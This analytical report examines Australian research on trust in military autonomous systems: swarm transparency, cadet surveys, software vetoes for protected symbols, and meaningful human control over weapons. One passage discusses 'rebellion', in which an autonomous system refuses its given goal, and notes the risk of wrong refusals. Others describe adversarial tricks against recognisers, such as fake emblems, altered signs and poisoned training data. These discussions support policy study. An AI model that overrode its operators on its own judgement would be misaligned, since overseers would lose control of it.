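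None of these experiments used a language model as the adviser, so they may be a poor guide to newer military software. In the vehicle experiment, the extra information came from the aid's actual calculation. A language model can produce a fluent justification that does not reflect how it reached its answer, and people who read it may become more confident without getting better at spotting errors.

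### Trusted autonomy at UNSW Canberra

Hussein Abbass, who co-wrote the paper on the drone experiment, is a professor of engineering and information technology at UNSW Canberra. His research with colleagues there and at DST Group is the main Australian attempt to work out what "trusted autonomy" would require. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, begin with an agent that acts in an environment and can withstand what the environment does to it, so an agent destroyed by its first action would not count as autonomous.

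Their account of action has three parts: intent, awareness and capability. Intent is what the agent is trying to bring about, awareness is its picture of how things are, and capability is whatever it can do to change that picture, usually by changing the world. The agent chooses its action based on the gap between intent and awareness. For example, a drone sent to photograph a bridge keeps flying if its cameras have not yet found the bridge, and chooses another route if it detects a storm ahead.

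The book distinguishes autonomy from automation by how uncertain the environment is. Fairly simple automation is enough in predictable conditions. This distinction makes trust a harder problem, because armies would want autonomous machines for the situations that nobody can fully specify or test beforehand.

Most research on the subject is about how people come to trust a machine. Abbass and colleagues think this approach is sensible if the goal is for people to accept the machine, but too narrow if the machine is autonomous. They argue that trust must then be mutual, with the machine also evaluating the human. In practice, software might estimate whether an order is genuine and whether the person giving it has the relevant facts.

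One chapter considers "rebellion", in which an autonomous system refuses a goal it is given. Abbass and colleagues call this an important requirement for trust when the machine has information that the action would be illegal. A commander would then also have to judge how far to trust the refusals. It would be valuable for a drone to refuse to attack a hospital, but if it regularly mistook barracks for hospitals, its commander would soon lose confidence in it and someone would probably switch the feature off.

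The final part of the book treats trustworthiness as necessary but not sufficient for people to trust a machine with tasks in complex environments. Several contributors argue that such machines need internal motivations, such as curiosity, because designers cannot write every goal in advance. This complicates testing because two machines that leave the factory identical may behave differently after different experiences, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

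In a chapter, Jason Scholz of DST Group shows how to change a neural network's training so that the network makes fewer errors of one kind in exchange for more of another. For example, a designer could make a classifier less likely to mistake an ambulance for a military truck, but more likely to mistake a truck for an ambulance. This is useful because some errors are much worse than others. However, an adversary who gained influence over the training could shift the errors in the opposite direction.

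Michael Lewis and his co-authors end their chapter by calling for a standard set of tasks for studying trust in robots. The swarm experiments suggest why the field needs one. Results from studies of foraging drones, a robot cloakroom and fighter pilots are hard to compare because the tasks, machines and consequences of error all differ.

John Harvey's chapter warns that although a swarm can lose several members and carry on, it is only weakly predictable, and if all the drones are identical, they share any design fault. Technology from Abbass's group "shepherds" swarms, which means it guides or reshapes a group of machines towards a goal. UNSW promotes this technology as verifiable, trustworthy and scalable to any size. Given Harvey's warning, that claim needs strong evidence.

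*Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (Hepworth, Baxter, Abbass and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way of making swarms easier to understand. The US Navy's research office paid for the work. Hepworth and colleagues criticise researchers for using "transparency" loosely, and define it as an overarching concept with three parts.

- Interpretability is roughly whether the operator can make sense of what the swarm communicates.
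- Explainability is whether the operator can find out why the swarm turned.
- Predictability is whether the operator can anticipate what it will do next.

On this account, transparency improves the operator's awareness of the situation, which lets people and swarms work together in a trustworthy way. The division is useful to designers because a swarm can do well on one part and badly on another. A simple swarm, for example, might be easy to predict without giving any explanation. But the architecture is a conceptual proposal, and the experiments on transparency support it only partly. They show that extra information can improve decisions overall while making people too ready to agree.

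### Devitt on when a weapon has good reason to act

Kate Devitt's chapter for *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* divides trustworthiness into competence and integrity. She later developed the competence side using epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), she asks what an autonomous weapon would need to know before it could justifiably act, partly to make legal reviews of new weapons more systematic. She does not argue for or against such weapons.

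Devitt starts from the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. A soldier knows that someone is a civilian if the identification is accurate, the soldier believes it, and the soldier is justified in believing it. Each condition can fail:

- The belief is false. A fighter hides his weapon, travels with a child and passes as a civilian.
- The soldier does not believe it. Good intelligence identifies the person as a civilian, but the soldier suspects that the enemy has faked it.
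- The belief is true but unjustified. The soldier sees Médecins Sans Frontières treating a man and concludes that he is a civilian. He is, but the organisation also treats fighters, so the soldier was lucky.

The last case has a practical consequence for machines. Suppose a drone normally confirms each target with its own cameras, a human operator and separate intelligence, but then loses its communications. Devitt argues that the cameras alone may not be enough and the drone may have to withdraw, even if they have identified the target correctly.

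Justified true belief may not be enough either. In examples named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, a justified belief is true only by coincidence. Devitt imagines a tank crew aiming at a military building. A normally reliable data feed shows civilians walking past, so the crew has good reason to think they are there. The enemy has replaced the feed with a fake, but real civilians happen to be walking past too. The crew is right, but would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty.

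The philosopher Robert Nozick's solution was to require that beliefs track the facts. The crew must believe civilians are present if they are, and must not believe it if they are not. This standard is useful for weapons because engineers can at least partly test it by changing the scene and checking whether the machine's output changes too. Devitt stresses that enemies will try to break the connection between a weapon's beliefs and reality.

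Modern neural networks create a further problem, because even their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Devitt's answer is reliabilism, the view that a belief can be justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain how. We accept a thermometer's reading on this basis. She adds Ernest Sosa's requirement that a belief be accurate because of the agent's competence. If a gust of wind carries a skilled archer's shot to the bullseye, the shot succeeds through luck rather than skill.

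Devitt also draws on the Bayesian view that beliefs come in degrees between 0 and 1 and should change with the evidence. She prefers a drone that navigates using beliefs that are merely probable but switches to a stricter standard before an attack meant to kill. That standard requires knowledge, a check by the drone on its own reasoning, and appropriate human input.

The proposal is sensible, but Devitt's examples avoid the hardest cases. She illustrates the combined approach with the Tomahawk cruise missile, which corrects its own course but flies to a target people have selected. Her example of a machine that acts only when it knows is the Phalanx, a ship's automatic gun. It checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. Devitt thinks this is safe because only offensive weapons could meet these three criteria, but a friendly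 aircraft might meet them too.

Another problem is that reliability always depends on conditions. A thermometer works in almost any room, but a classifier that performs well in a desert may fail in wet forest or against decoys. To justify a particular attack, Devitt's approach needs tests under conditions close to those of the attack, and some way for the machine or its operator to detect that conditions have changed.

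She expects people to hold autonomous weapons to a much higher standard than soldiers, because a software error could recur across hundreds or thousands of copies. This reason applies even if nobody was negligent, so it supports a stricter standard better than Sparrow's appeal to what soldiers can always refrain from doing.

### What officer cadets said about working with armed robots

In early 2019, Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), they wrote that they believed it was the largest survey of serving military personnel on the subject at the time. Almost all the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 27% were women. In the sample, 45% were army cadets, 33% were air force and 22% were navy.

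The main question was how willing they would be to deploy in a team that used potentially lethal robots on a combat mission. It described four levels of autonomy, whose wording appears in Galliott and Wyatt (2021), *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*. In paraphrase:

1. A human operator controls every function.
2. Human operators control the robot, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions independently.
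3. The robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight.
4. The robot imitates human-level decision-making, creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes.

Only 3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to work with the first robot, and 6% with the second. For the third, 51.7% were still willing or somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that "a significant majority" would be unwilling to work with the fourth, but their figures do not seem to support this. About 47% overall were unwilling or somewhat unwilling (42% in the navy, 48% in the army and 50% in the air force).

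The likely explanation is that they counted uncertain respondents as opponents. They do this elsewhere, reporting that almost 52% of army cadets "expressed discomfort" about the third robot, when about 35% were unwilling to some degree and the other 16% were unsure.

Galliott and Wyatt describe the third robot as semi-autonomous, but it decides how to use force within a set area without direct oversight, so it probably meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. If so, a slim majority of cadets were willing to deploy with such a weapon. The fourth robot is much more advanced and sets its own tasks, so reluctance to serve beside it is little evidence of attitudes to a drone that searches for tanks.

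Cadets also rated ten possible benefits and thirteen risks of robots. Between 83% and 89% considered reducing harm to Australian forces, allies or civilians an important benefit. Fewer than 12% said the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants, which Galliott and Wyatt saw as a warning sign and a reason for more ethics training. Over 86% considered targeting accuracy an important risk, and 83% said the same about safety. More cadets worried about losing human control (75.5%) than about accountability (59.4%), even though philosophers have written much about the responsibility gap.

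Respondents in the 2021 article also ranked who should be responsible if the third kind of robot made an error while following the manufacturer's instructions. The scale ran from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible". Respondents could not answer that a particular party bore no responsibility, or that nobody did, so the question could not test whether cadets shared Sparrow's concern.

Galliott and Wyatt recommend getting cadets used to autonomous systems through training, partly to "dispel remaining myths". War games could help future officers calibrate their trust by teaching them what a machine does well and badly. But the cadets' reluctance was not obviously a mistake, because the questions gave no error rates for the robots and it is reasonable to be wary of an armed machine of unknown reliability. Training that only made cadets more comfortable would raise their trust without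 matching it more closely to the machines' reliability.

In a separate article on design, Galliott and Wyatt report that difficulty of use was less of a barrier for these future officers than doubts about whether a system made decisions reliably and transparently, and whether they could monitor it. The features they asked about included a way to see the robot's confidence in its decisions. The Western Australian experiment suggests that such a display may not help much unless officers also learn what to do when confidence is low.

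Findings about the same population can sound quite different depending on what researchers emphasise. In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka conclude from survey data that academy cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". The wording of a question can also change the answers. Galliott and Wyatt cite an American study in which public opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when respondents were told that the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones.

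The surveys are good evidence of what one group of trainees thought about hypothetical robots in 2019, but weak evidence of what commanders would do. Few of the cadets can have seen combat. A cadet who says they are unwilling to deploy with a robot may still go when ordered, and a lieutenant under fire might rely on a machine they once said in a survey they would refuse. Many of the 2019 cadets should be junior officers by now, so researchers could ask them again. Galliott and Wyatt themselves proposed follow-up interviews and a survey of experienced non-commissioned officers, who advise junior officers in combat.

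Experiments with realistic tasks would be even more informative. *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) describes a UNSW experiment in which cadets worked with the Athena AI vision system as it identified people, vehicles and carried objects approaching a checkpoint. The Australian Army Research Centre describes another experiment, in which participants made choices in battlefield scenarios with AI support and then answered open-ended questions. To measure calibrated trust, such experiments need to include cases where the machine is wrong and record how often participants notice.

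## Ethical limits built into the weapon

People make targeting mistakes too, such as ordering a missile strike on a building that turns out to be a hospital. Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, who was by then also chief scientist of the TAS centre, proposed in 2018 that weapons should carry software to stop such attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), they ask why a missile with an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target, could not recognise a red cross and abort the strike.

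### Minimally-just and maximally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz call their proposal minimally-just AI. The software can only veto an attack, and only when it recognises something that is plainly unlawful to attack: a protected symbol such as the red cross, a protected place such as a hospital, or a person who is surrendering. Scholz and Galliott's *AI in Weapons*, the conference version of the article, mentions people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight, for example because of wounds) only as a possible addition to this list.

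Maximally-just AI would judge everything that is ethically permitted or required, including whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. It could therefore decide that an attack should go ahead even in a situation its engineers had not foreseen.

Galliott and Scholz consider the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and two colleagues described in a 2009 technical report, the most advanced step towards maximally-just AI. When a robot's planning software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks that action against constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own instructions on when it may fire. The constraints are written in formal logic, including deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The governor is meant to ensure that whatever the robot then does is permissible.

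Arkin's governor and minimally-just AI can both stop an attack, but the governor checks proposals from the robot's own software, whereas minimally-just AI checks an order from a person. The governor also has to assess proportionality, while minimally-just AI needs only a short list of things never to hit.

Galliott and Scholz think maximally-just AI might do some good but is not morally required, and could even be unethical. They argue that more complicated rules create more chances for fatal errors, especially when interests conflict, and that people who leave hard decisions to a machine may lose the skill to make them. They also doubt that a small, disposable weapon could carry enough computing power, though that depends on the hardware available at the time.

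Their conference version claims that minimally-just AI "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action to harm protected persons". This is true only in the sense that the software cannot start an attack, because a missile headed for a hospital will still hit it if the software fails to recognise the hospital.

### From the camera to the veto

The proposed weapon works roughly as follows.

1. People choose a target and send its details to the weapon.
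2. The weapon's sensors observe the target area.
3. Software looks for protected symbols and signs of surrender, and can compare the location with a stored list of protected sites.
4. If it finds something protected that the people who chose the target did not expect, the weapon follows a failsafe setting instead of the order.
5. The system keeps a log so that investigators can review what happened.

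Each step can fail, starting with the sensors. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, most of them at German armed forces institutions, point out in *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024) that a painted red cross is visible only in ordinary light. They describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches an area about 150 metres in radius. It checks a target's shape, material and temperature, and attacks without human confirmation if two of the three match. A painted emblem would make little difference to any of these, so the shell would need another sensor to recognise one.

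In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), Devitt, Scholz and colleagues discuss the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and attacks by the Saudi-led coalition on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, but the attackers mistook them for military targets. Devitt and colleagues suggest that symbol recognition could have saved medical workers in Yemen. They also note that coloured markings may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor, and software that received only the same infrared image would have the same problem. A stored list of hospital coordinates, a simpler part of the proposal, might have helped more because it would not depend on the camera, though it would not protect a medical tent set up that morning.

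The published trials show that recognition is feasible, but not how well it works. Devitt and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, an open-source program that finds and labels objects in images, on video of a mobile military hospital. The program marked the tents, the trucks and the red crosses on them. In trials for the TAS centre, two companies used similar software to identify a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. The article shows selected pictures and gives no error rates.

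Faster R-CNN dates from about 2016, and newer vision models may well do better. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical system in which a drone detects wounded soldiers and an AI assistant reports them to the operator. The scenario gives an idea of what designers now want from such software, but not of how accurate it is. Devitt and colleagues also propose a rule against building military recognisers on models trained with unverified data, because an enemy could have planted misleading examples. Such a rule would probably exclude many of the strongest current models, which were trained on enormous collections of images that nobody checked one by one.

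### How often a veto would be right

A recogniser can catch most unlawful attacks and still be wrong in most of its vetoes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a force proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 involve a protected object. The recogniser catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It stops 19 unlawful attacks and misses 1, but it also blocks 49 of the 980 lawful attacks. Only 19 of its 68 vetoes, or 28%, are correct.

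Devitt and colleagues expect wrong vetoes to be infrequent, and in this example they affect fewer than 5% of all attacks. But almost three-quarters of the vetoes an operator sees are false alarms. Many operators would probably start overriding vetoes out of habit, much as the pilots in the aircraft-icing study rejected low-confidence advice. If an operator overrode every second veto without checking it, the force would attack nine or ten of the protected objects that the software had caught.

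Ignoring a veto would be a bad mistake, because a veto is useful evidence even when it is usually wrong. It raises the chance that a given attack involves a protected object from 2% to 28%. Given the legal duty to take precautions, going ahead without a second look would be hard to defend if there was time for one. Training could teach operators to treat a veto as a reason to check again, although soldiers under fire may not be able to wait.

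The share of correct vetoes depends heavily on how often people propose unlawful attacks in the first place.

| Protected objects per 1,000 attacks | Lawful attacks wrongly flagged | Correct vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 5% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 28% |

If a careful force makes a tenth as many targeting errors as another, its software for recognising protected objects must raise about a tenth as many false alarms for a veto to be equally likely to be correct. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for a veto, but the software will then usually miss more protected objects.

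The 95% figure may also be too high. Devitt and colleagues set out the eight possible combinations of what the object is, what the operator thinks it is and what the software detects. The software prevents an unlawful attack in only one of them, where it recognises a protected object that the operator has failed to identify as protected. So it has to perform well in the cases that people get wrong, where smoke or darkness may have caused the mistake. If it recognised only 60% of these objects, it would stop 12 unlawful attacks and miss 8, and about 20% of its vetoes would be correct.

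To deal with unfamiliar conditions, Galliott and Scholz mainly propose openly sharing the code and images, including pictures of red crosses in realistic settings, so that many countries can test and improve the software. This would help with weather and terrain, but it would also give an enemy a copy to practise against.

When a missile in flight has no operator to consult, the software's veto takes effect automatically and nobody can ignore it. But if the software keeps blocking lawful attacks, a commander may decide to switch it off.

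### Fake symbols and altered ones

An enemy could trigger the veto by painting red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, the war crime of exploiting an enemy's respect for protected status, and that a false emblem would attract attention. An army could ask the Red Cross whether it had a facility there. Galliott and Scholz also designed the veto to respond only to unexpected protected objects, so if the attack's planners have already concluded that a symbol is fake, they can set the weapon to expect it.

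This deals with many fakes, but it also limits the veto. If planners mistake a real hospital for a disguised headquarters, they will mark its red cross as expected in the weapon's settings, and the veto will not operate. A commander could use the same setting to attack a hospital on purpose. Minimally-just AI therefore guards against oversights but offers little protection from bad judgement or bad intentions.

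Devitt and colleagues consider a tank with a red cross on its side. Good software would detect the tank's outline as well as the cross, and other sources could show that no aid vehicle was in the area. Identification is harder when armies use the same armoured vehicle for medical and combat work, as they often do. Hinck and colleagues show two British vehicles of the same model, one for engineers and one for medics, that differ mainly in small emblems.

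In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), an earlier version of their article, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues argue that an automatic halt could invite misuse, because a fake emblem becomes more valuable if it reliably stops a weapon. A drone with limited communications might never report that it had avoided a target, so the deception could go unnoticed. If the enemy in the worked example paints red crosses on 50 of the 980 lawful targets, the recogniser flags almost all 50, and the share of vetoes that are correct falls from 28% to about 17%, even though the software has recognised the symbols correctly.

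Hinck and colleagues propose an electronic emblem with a digital certificate like those websites use to prove their identity. A neutral body, preferably the International Committee of the Red Cross, would issue the certificates and could revoke them after misuse. This would make forgery much harder, but an enemy could still jam the signal.

The opposite trick is to alter a real emblem so that the software fails to recognise it. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put markings that resembled wear on stop signs, and an image classifier labelled every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Another team repeated the test with detectors, which first have to find the sign in a whole scene, and they identified it correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz attribute the original result partly to the researchers cropping the images by hand. They think it is hard to imagine a marking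 that would defeat a detector at every angle and distance, but accept that more research is needed. The second experiment is good evidence against that particular attack, but it does not rule out better ones, and an attacker may only need to fool the weapon from the direction of its approach.

### Recognising surrender

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), though sympathetic to autonomous weapons, notes that critics doubt machines can recognise the subtle cues of surrender. Unlike a red cross, which has a standard design, surrender takes many forms, and the person surrendering may be wounded or still carrying a weapon.

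Devitt and colleagues suggest treating surrender as a sequence: someone holds a gun, puts it down and then raises their hands. This is more reliable than judging a single image, but the weapon's sensors must observe the person long enough to capture every step. Hinck and colleagues estimate that sensors can recognise predefined signs from roughly 100 metres. A missile travelling at 240 metres a second would cover that distance in less than half a second. A drone that can hover has a much better chance of detecting the whole sequence.

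Wounded people are even harder to identify because, as Sparrow points out, they can look like soldiers lying in ambush. Hinck and colleagues propose training software on drone footage to recognise the postures of wounded people, but they report no results. They also suggest putting a radio tag on every portable weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Even if every manufacturer agreed, soldiers would have a reason to remove their tags, since doing so would make them appear protected.

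Devitt and colleagues also suggest letting people surrender by beacon or text message. That would remove much of the ambiguity for soldiers with working equipment, though the system would need safeguards against false messages.

Galliott and Scholz accept that these recognition problems range from easy to difficult, and expect the technology to improve. Their strongest reply is that the software can be worthwhile without recognising every surrender. If a person has ordered the attack and the software misses a surrender, the outcome is no worse than it would have been without the software, provided the operator was just as careful. This reply does not work for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the software may then be the only means of detecting the surrender.

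### Whether a veto makes the weapon acceptable

Toby Walsh told Computerworld that autonomous weapons would carry out any order, "however evil it was". Minimally-just AI, a built-in veto, would block some orders, but Hinck and colleagues warn that a state could disable it and blame a software failure. A government could also cite the veto as proof that the weapon is humane.

Galliott and Scholz worry that the campaign against autonomous weapons demands a complete ban on AI in weapons, which would also prohibit life-saving features. This seems to overstate what campaigners want. According to Computerworld, the 2017 Australian letter opposed weapons that remove "meaningful human control" over selecting targets and using lethal force. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, calls for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons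 designed to target people and strictly limit the rest. A missile aimed by a person, with software that can only stop it, would probably be lawful under either approach, so someone can support both a ban and minimally-just AI.

The proposal also covers less than some of Galliott and Scholz's examples suggest. In one, a guided bomb hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives. A train has no protective emblem and is not surrendering, so the software would need to recognise civilians in general, which is much harder. Most of the benefit may depend on this ability. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, most of which happened because people missed signs that civilians were present or mistook them for fighters. Recognising emblems would help only with the incidents that involved marked people or places.

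The veto also would not restore the human freedom to show mercy. *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, defends that freedom even when someone spares an enemy on a whim. Minimally-just AI leaves room for that decision when a person chooses each target, but on an autonomous weapon it would stop only what is on its list of prohibited attacks.

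A built-in limit might also make people less careful. Galliott and Scholz (2020) themselves list complacency and the transfer of responsibility to the machine as possible consequences. How much this matters depends on the catch rate. In the worked example, the force would carry out 20 unlawful attacks without the recogniser. If the recogniser catches 95%, operators could propose twenty times as many unlawful attacks before the number carried out returned to 20. If it catches 60%, two and a half times as many would be enough.

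## Human control over autonomous weapons

A software veto can stop some unlawful attacks, but armed forces still have to decide how much of an attack people should control. Diplomats and campaigners mostly discuss this in terms of "meaningful human control", the requirement that people understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The group has argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them is involved in the attack but does not really control it.

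Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is mainly concerned with control over selecting a target and firing on it. In SafeGround's *Stay In Command Transcripts* (2025), she divides meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational parts. These would include giving the operator time to think, building a weapon that behaves predictably, and limiting where and how long it can operate.

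Nobody has settled how much human control is enough. States have held dedicated UN talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025) reports some progress on human control but no meaningful outcome, and blames a handful of states that exploit the consensus rule. Kate Devitt, in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and notes that some people wonder why "control" alone is not enough. A qualifier is probably needed because even a fire button gives a person some control.

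### Two conditions, applied to one attack

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They proposed two conditions.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

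Suppose an officer launches a drone to search a valley for forty minutes and destroy a mobile radar. The officer also wants to spare civilians. After twenty-five minutes, the drone finds the radar parked beside a farmhouse with a family in the yard.

The tracking condition depends on whether the family's presence changes what the drone does. A drone that homes in on the radar's signal will attack whether or not the family is there, so it responds to only one of the officer's reasons, while a drone that detects the family and breaks off responds to both. This condition is close to Nozick's test for knowledge, and engineers can check it in much the same way.

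If the drone kills the family after the officer launched it over farmland knowing that it could not detect people, investigators can trace the deaths to the officer. But the officer's briefing may have left out this weakness, while an engineer who knew about it had no idea that anyone would use the drone near farms. Neither would then have known both facts, and it is doubtful that the attack would satisfy the tracing condition.

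A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. The officer who knowingly launches the crude drone is answerable for it, but the drone still does not respond to the family's presence. Neither condition requires a person to approve the strike, and approval based on a blurred image may not help meet either condition.

An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes meaningful human control as something that emerges from many interactions between people and technology over time. It distinguishes prior control, where people make the moral decisions before a problem occurs, from real-time control. It also identifies a problem for supporters of a treaty. Inspectors can test a weapon for a banned chemical, but they cannot tell whether a drone is under meaningful human control by examining it, because the same drone may be under control in one place with one officer and not in another.

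### The nine stages of Australia's system of control

Australia's official account relies heavily on control exercised before a weapon is used. In 2019 Australia submitted a paper to the Geneva talks describing a "system of control", a series of legal, technical and command measures applied throughout a weapon's life. Devitt and Copeland list the system's nine stages, and Devitt's chapter summarises what people decide at each one. The radar drone shows what each stage could involve.

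1. **Legal and policy framework.** The government decides what the military may acquire and for what purposes, within domestic and international law. It might want radar-hunting drones for wars between states but not for peacekeeping.
2. **Design and development.** Designers and their military customers choose the drone's functions, safeguards and controls. Someone decides here whether it will carry a camera capable of detecting people.
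3. **Testing, evaluation and review.** Testers check the software and identify its limits, and lawyers review whether the weapon is lawful. Someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable.
4. **Acceptance, training and certification.** Defence decides whether to take the drone into service and who is qualified to operate it.
5. **Pre-deployment selection.** Planners choose weapons for a particular operation. They could decide against the drone.
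6. **Weapon use parameters.** They set the limits of its use, such as this valley, forty minutes and one type of radar.
7. **Pre-deployment certification and training.** The government approves the deployment, and commanders confirm that the unit is ready for the conditions it will face.
8. **Strategic and military controls for the use of force.** Commanders issue rules of engagement and targeting directives, and an authorised officer decides to launch.
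9. **After-action evaluation.** Investigators compare what the drone did with what people intended, and can recommend changes to any earlier stage.

Once the officer launches the drone in stage eight, nobody has to make another decision before it attacks. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Sanders (2024) argues that with suitable design choices and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could comply with the law of armed conflict when carrying out lethal strikes, even with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Sanders is a legal scholar at the University of Queensland who served in the Australian Army for several decades. General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, was similarly flexible. The Defence Science and Technology Group report on the 2019 ethics workshop quotes him as saying that human discretion at some point was important,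 but "that point of interface will vary".

Sanders compares the system with the controls on an ordinary rifle. A government decides to buy the rifle, testers confirm that it works as expected and meets legal standards, an instructor teaches the soldier to use it, and a commander authorises the soldier to fire. The comparison shows that armies already control weapons at many points, but it omits the most important difference, which is that a soldier with a rifle normally sees the target before firing and can notice a child that none of the earlier controls anticipated.

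### Whether earlier decisions can replace a later one

An earlier decision can replace a later one if people already know the relevant facts, or if the weapon can detect a change and respond properly. Testers can establish in advance how well the drone recognises a type of radar, but they cannot know whether a family will be in the yard.

Time limits reduce the risk that civilians arrive after the officer's last check. If civilians arrive near the radar at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that someone arrives after that check is slightly under 1% over five minutes, about 6% over forty minutes and 45% over six hours. A tight limit at stage six can therefore make a decision at the moment of attack much less important. The case for omitting that decision is strongest for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles for a few minutes in an empty sea, and weakest for a drone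 that waits over a town all afternoon.

Proportionality is harder to assess in advance, because the value of destroying the radar may change during the battle. If friendly aircraft have already left the area, destroying it may achieve little. Sanders suggests that a control set during programming or deployment could prevent the weapon from being used where it cannot adequately assess proportionality. Applied strictly, this control would forbid many autonomous attacks in advance, so no decision about them would be needed at the moment of attack.

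Having nine stages may also be less safe than it sounds. Suppose three separate checks each miss 20% of serious software faults. If the misses are independent, fewer than 1% of faults get past all three. If the checks all rely on the same flawed test data and miss the same faults, 20% still get past. Sanders notes that the legal reviewers work from testing data and information supplied by the weapon's developers, so some of the nine stages are not independent.

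Sanders supports the approach but acknowledges its weaknesses. She says it mostly reframes how Australia already buys and uses weapons, which makes it easy to adopt, but also easy to adopt superficially, with no extra spending on the problems of autonomy. Participants at a University of Queensland conference considered it a useful "strawman" that now needed detail. It has to specify what standard a machine must meet, how a limit set at one stage will bind people at later stages, and which legal judgements people must make in real time.

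She also warns that people at every stage could assume that the law is someone else's responsibility. The tracing condition suggests a partial remedy, which is to require the officer who authorises the launch to understand the limits identified in the earlier stages, because having nine people who each understand one stage would not be enough.

### Advance control directives

Devitt's proposal concerns what that officer should decide and record. She prefers the term "meaningful human command", under which an identifiable person directs the machine and answers for what it does without having to control it constantly. She thinks real-time control fails when a person has too many machines to follow, as with a swarm; when the machines act too quickly, as in defence against a cyberattack; or when they do so little for so long, like a surveillance vehicle crossing a deep ocean, that the person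 watching stops paying attention.

Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. An advance control directive would do something similar for a machine that is out of contact. For the radar drone, the commander would fix the following beforehand, with help from lawyers, engineers and simulation experts:

- a description of the drone, including its weaknesses
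- the terrain and weather in which the directive applies
- the types of mission that it authorises
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and willingness to take risks
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures
- what to do about a damaged drone
- what the drone must record for later review.

The commander who signs the directive would need to know the drone in detail. More senior commanders would need a summary of its main decision points and would accept ultimate responsibility for deploying it. Devitt adds that a commander who receives only some of the relevant information cannot properly consent to the directive, and so cannot be fully responsible for what follows. This would help in the case of the misleading briefing, because the commander would have a reason to insist on hearing about the camera.

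Devitt claims only that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, someone should explain why in a directive that others can examine. Her less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and software that counters cyberattacks.

A directive covers a specified period in which people cannot intervene. During that time, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive. When contact resumes, it gives the commander a record of its actions. Devitt leaves the operational limits to each country. A sensible directive for the radar drone would end its authority to attack after forty minutes, or earlier if the drone left the valley, lost a sensor it needed or met a situation the directive did not cover. The drone should then hold its fire and return, because an expired directive gives it no authority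 to attack.

Some of these limits are much more dependable than others. A clock can enforce the forty-minute limit, but recognising an unfamiliar situation is difficult, as one of Devitt's examples shows. A ground vehicle's software may report 95% confidence that an object is an enemy truck when fog is making every vehicle look like a truck, or when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to deceive it. A directive that allowed attacks above 95% confidence would then authorise a mistaken attack.

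The medical precedent also has weaknesses. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, largely because patients cannot foresee how their condition will change. She replies that machines are easier to limit than people, so commanders might plan successfully for a small set of functions, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. But doctors and relatives can notice when a patient did not foresee the present situation and interpret the directive accordingly, and nobody is with the drone to do this. Patients also accept risks to themselves, whereas the drone endangers people who did not consent, such as the family in the farmyard.

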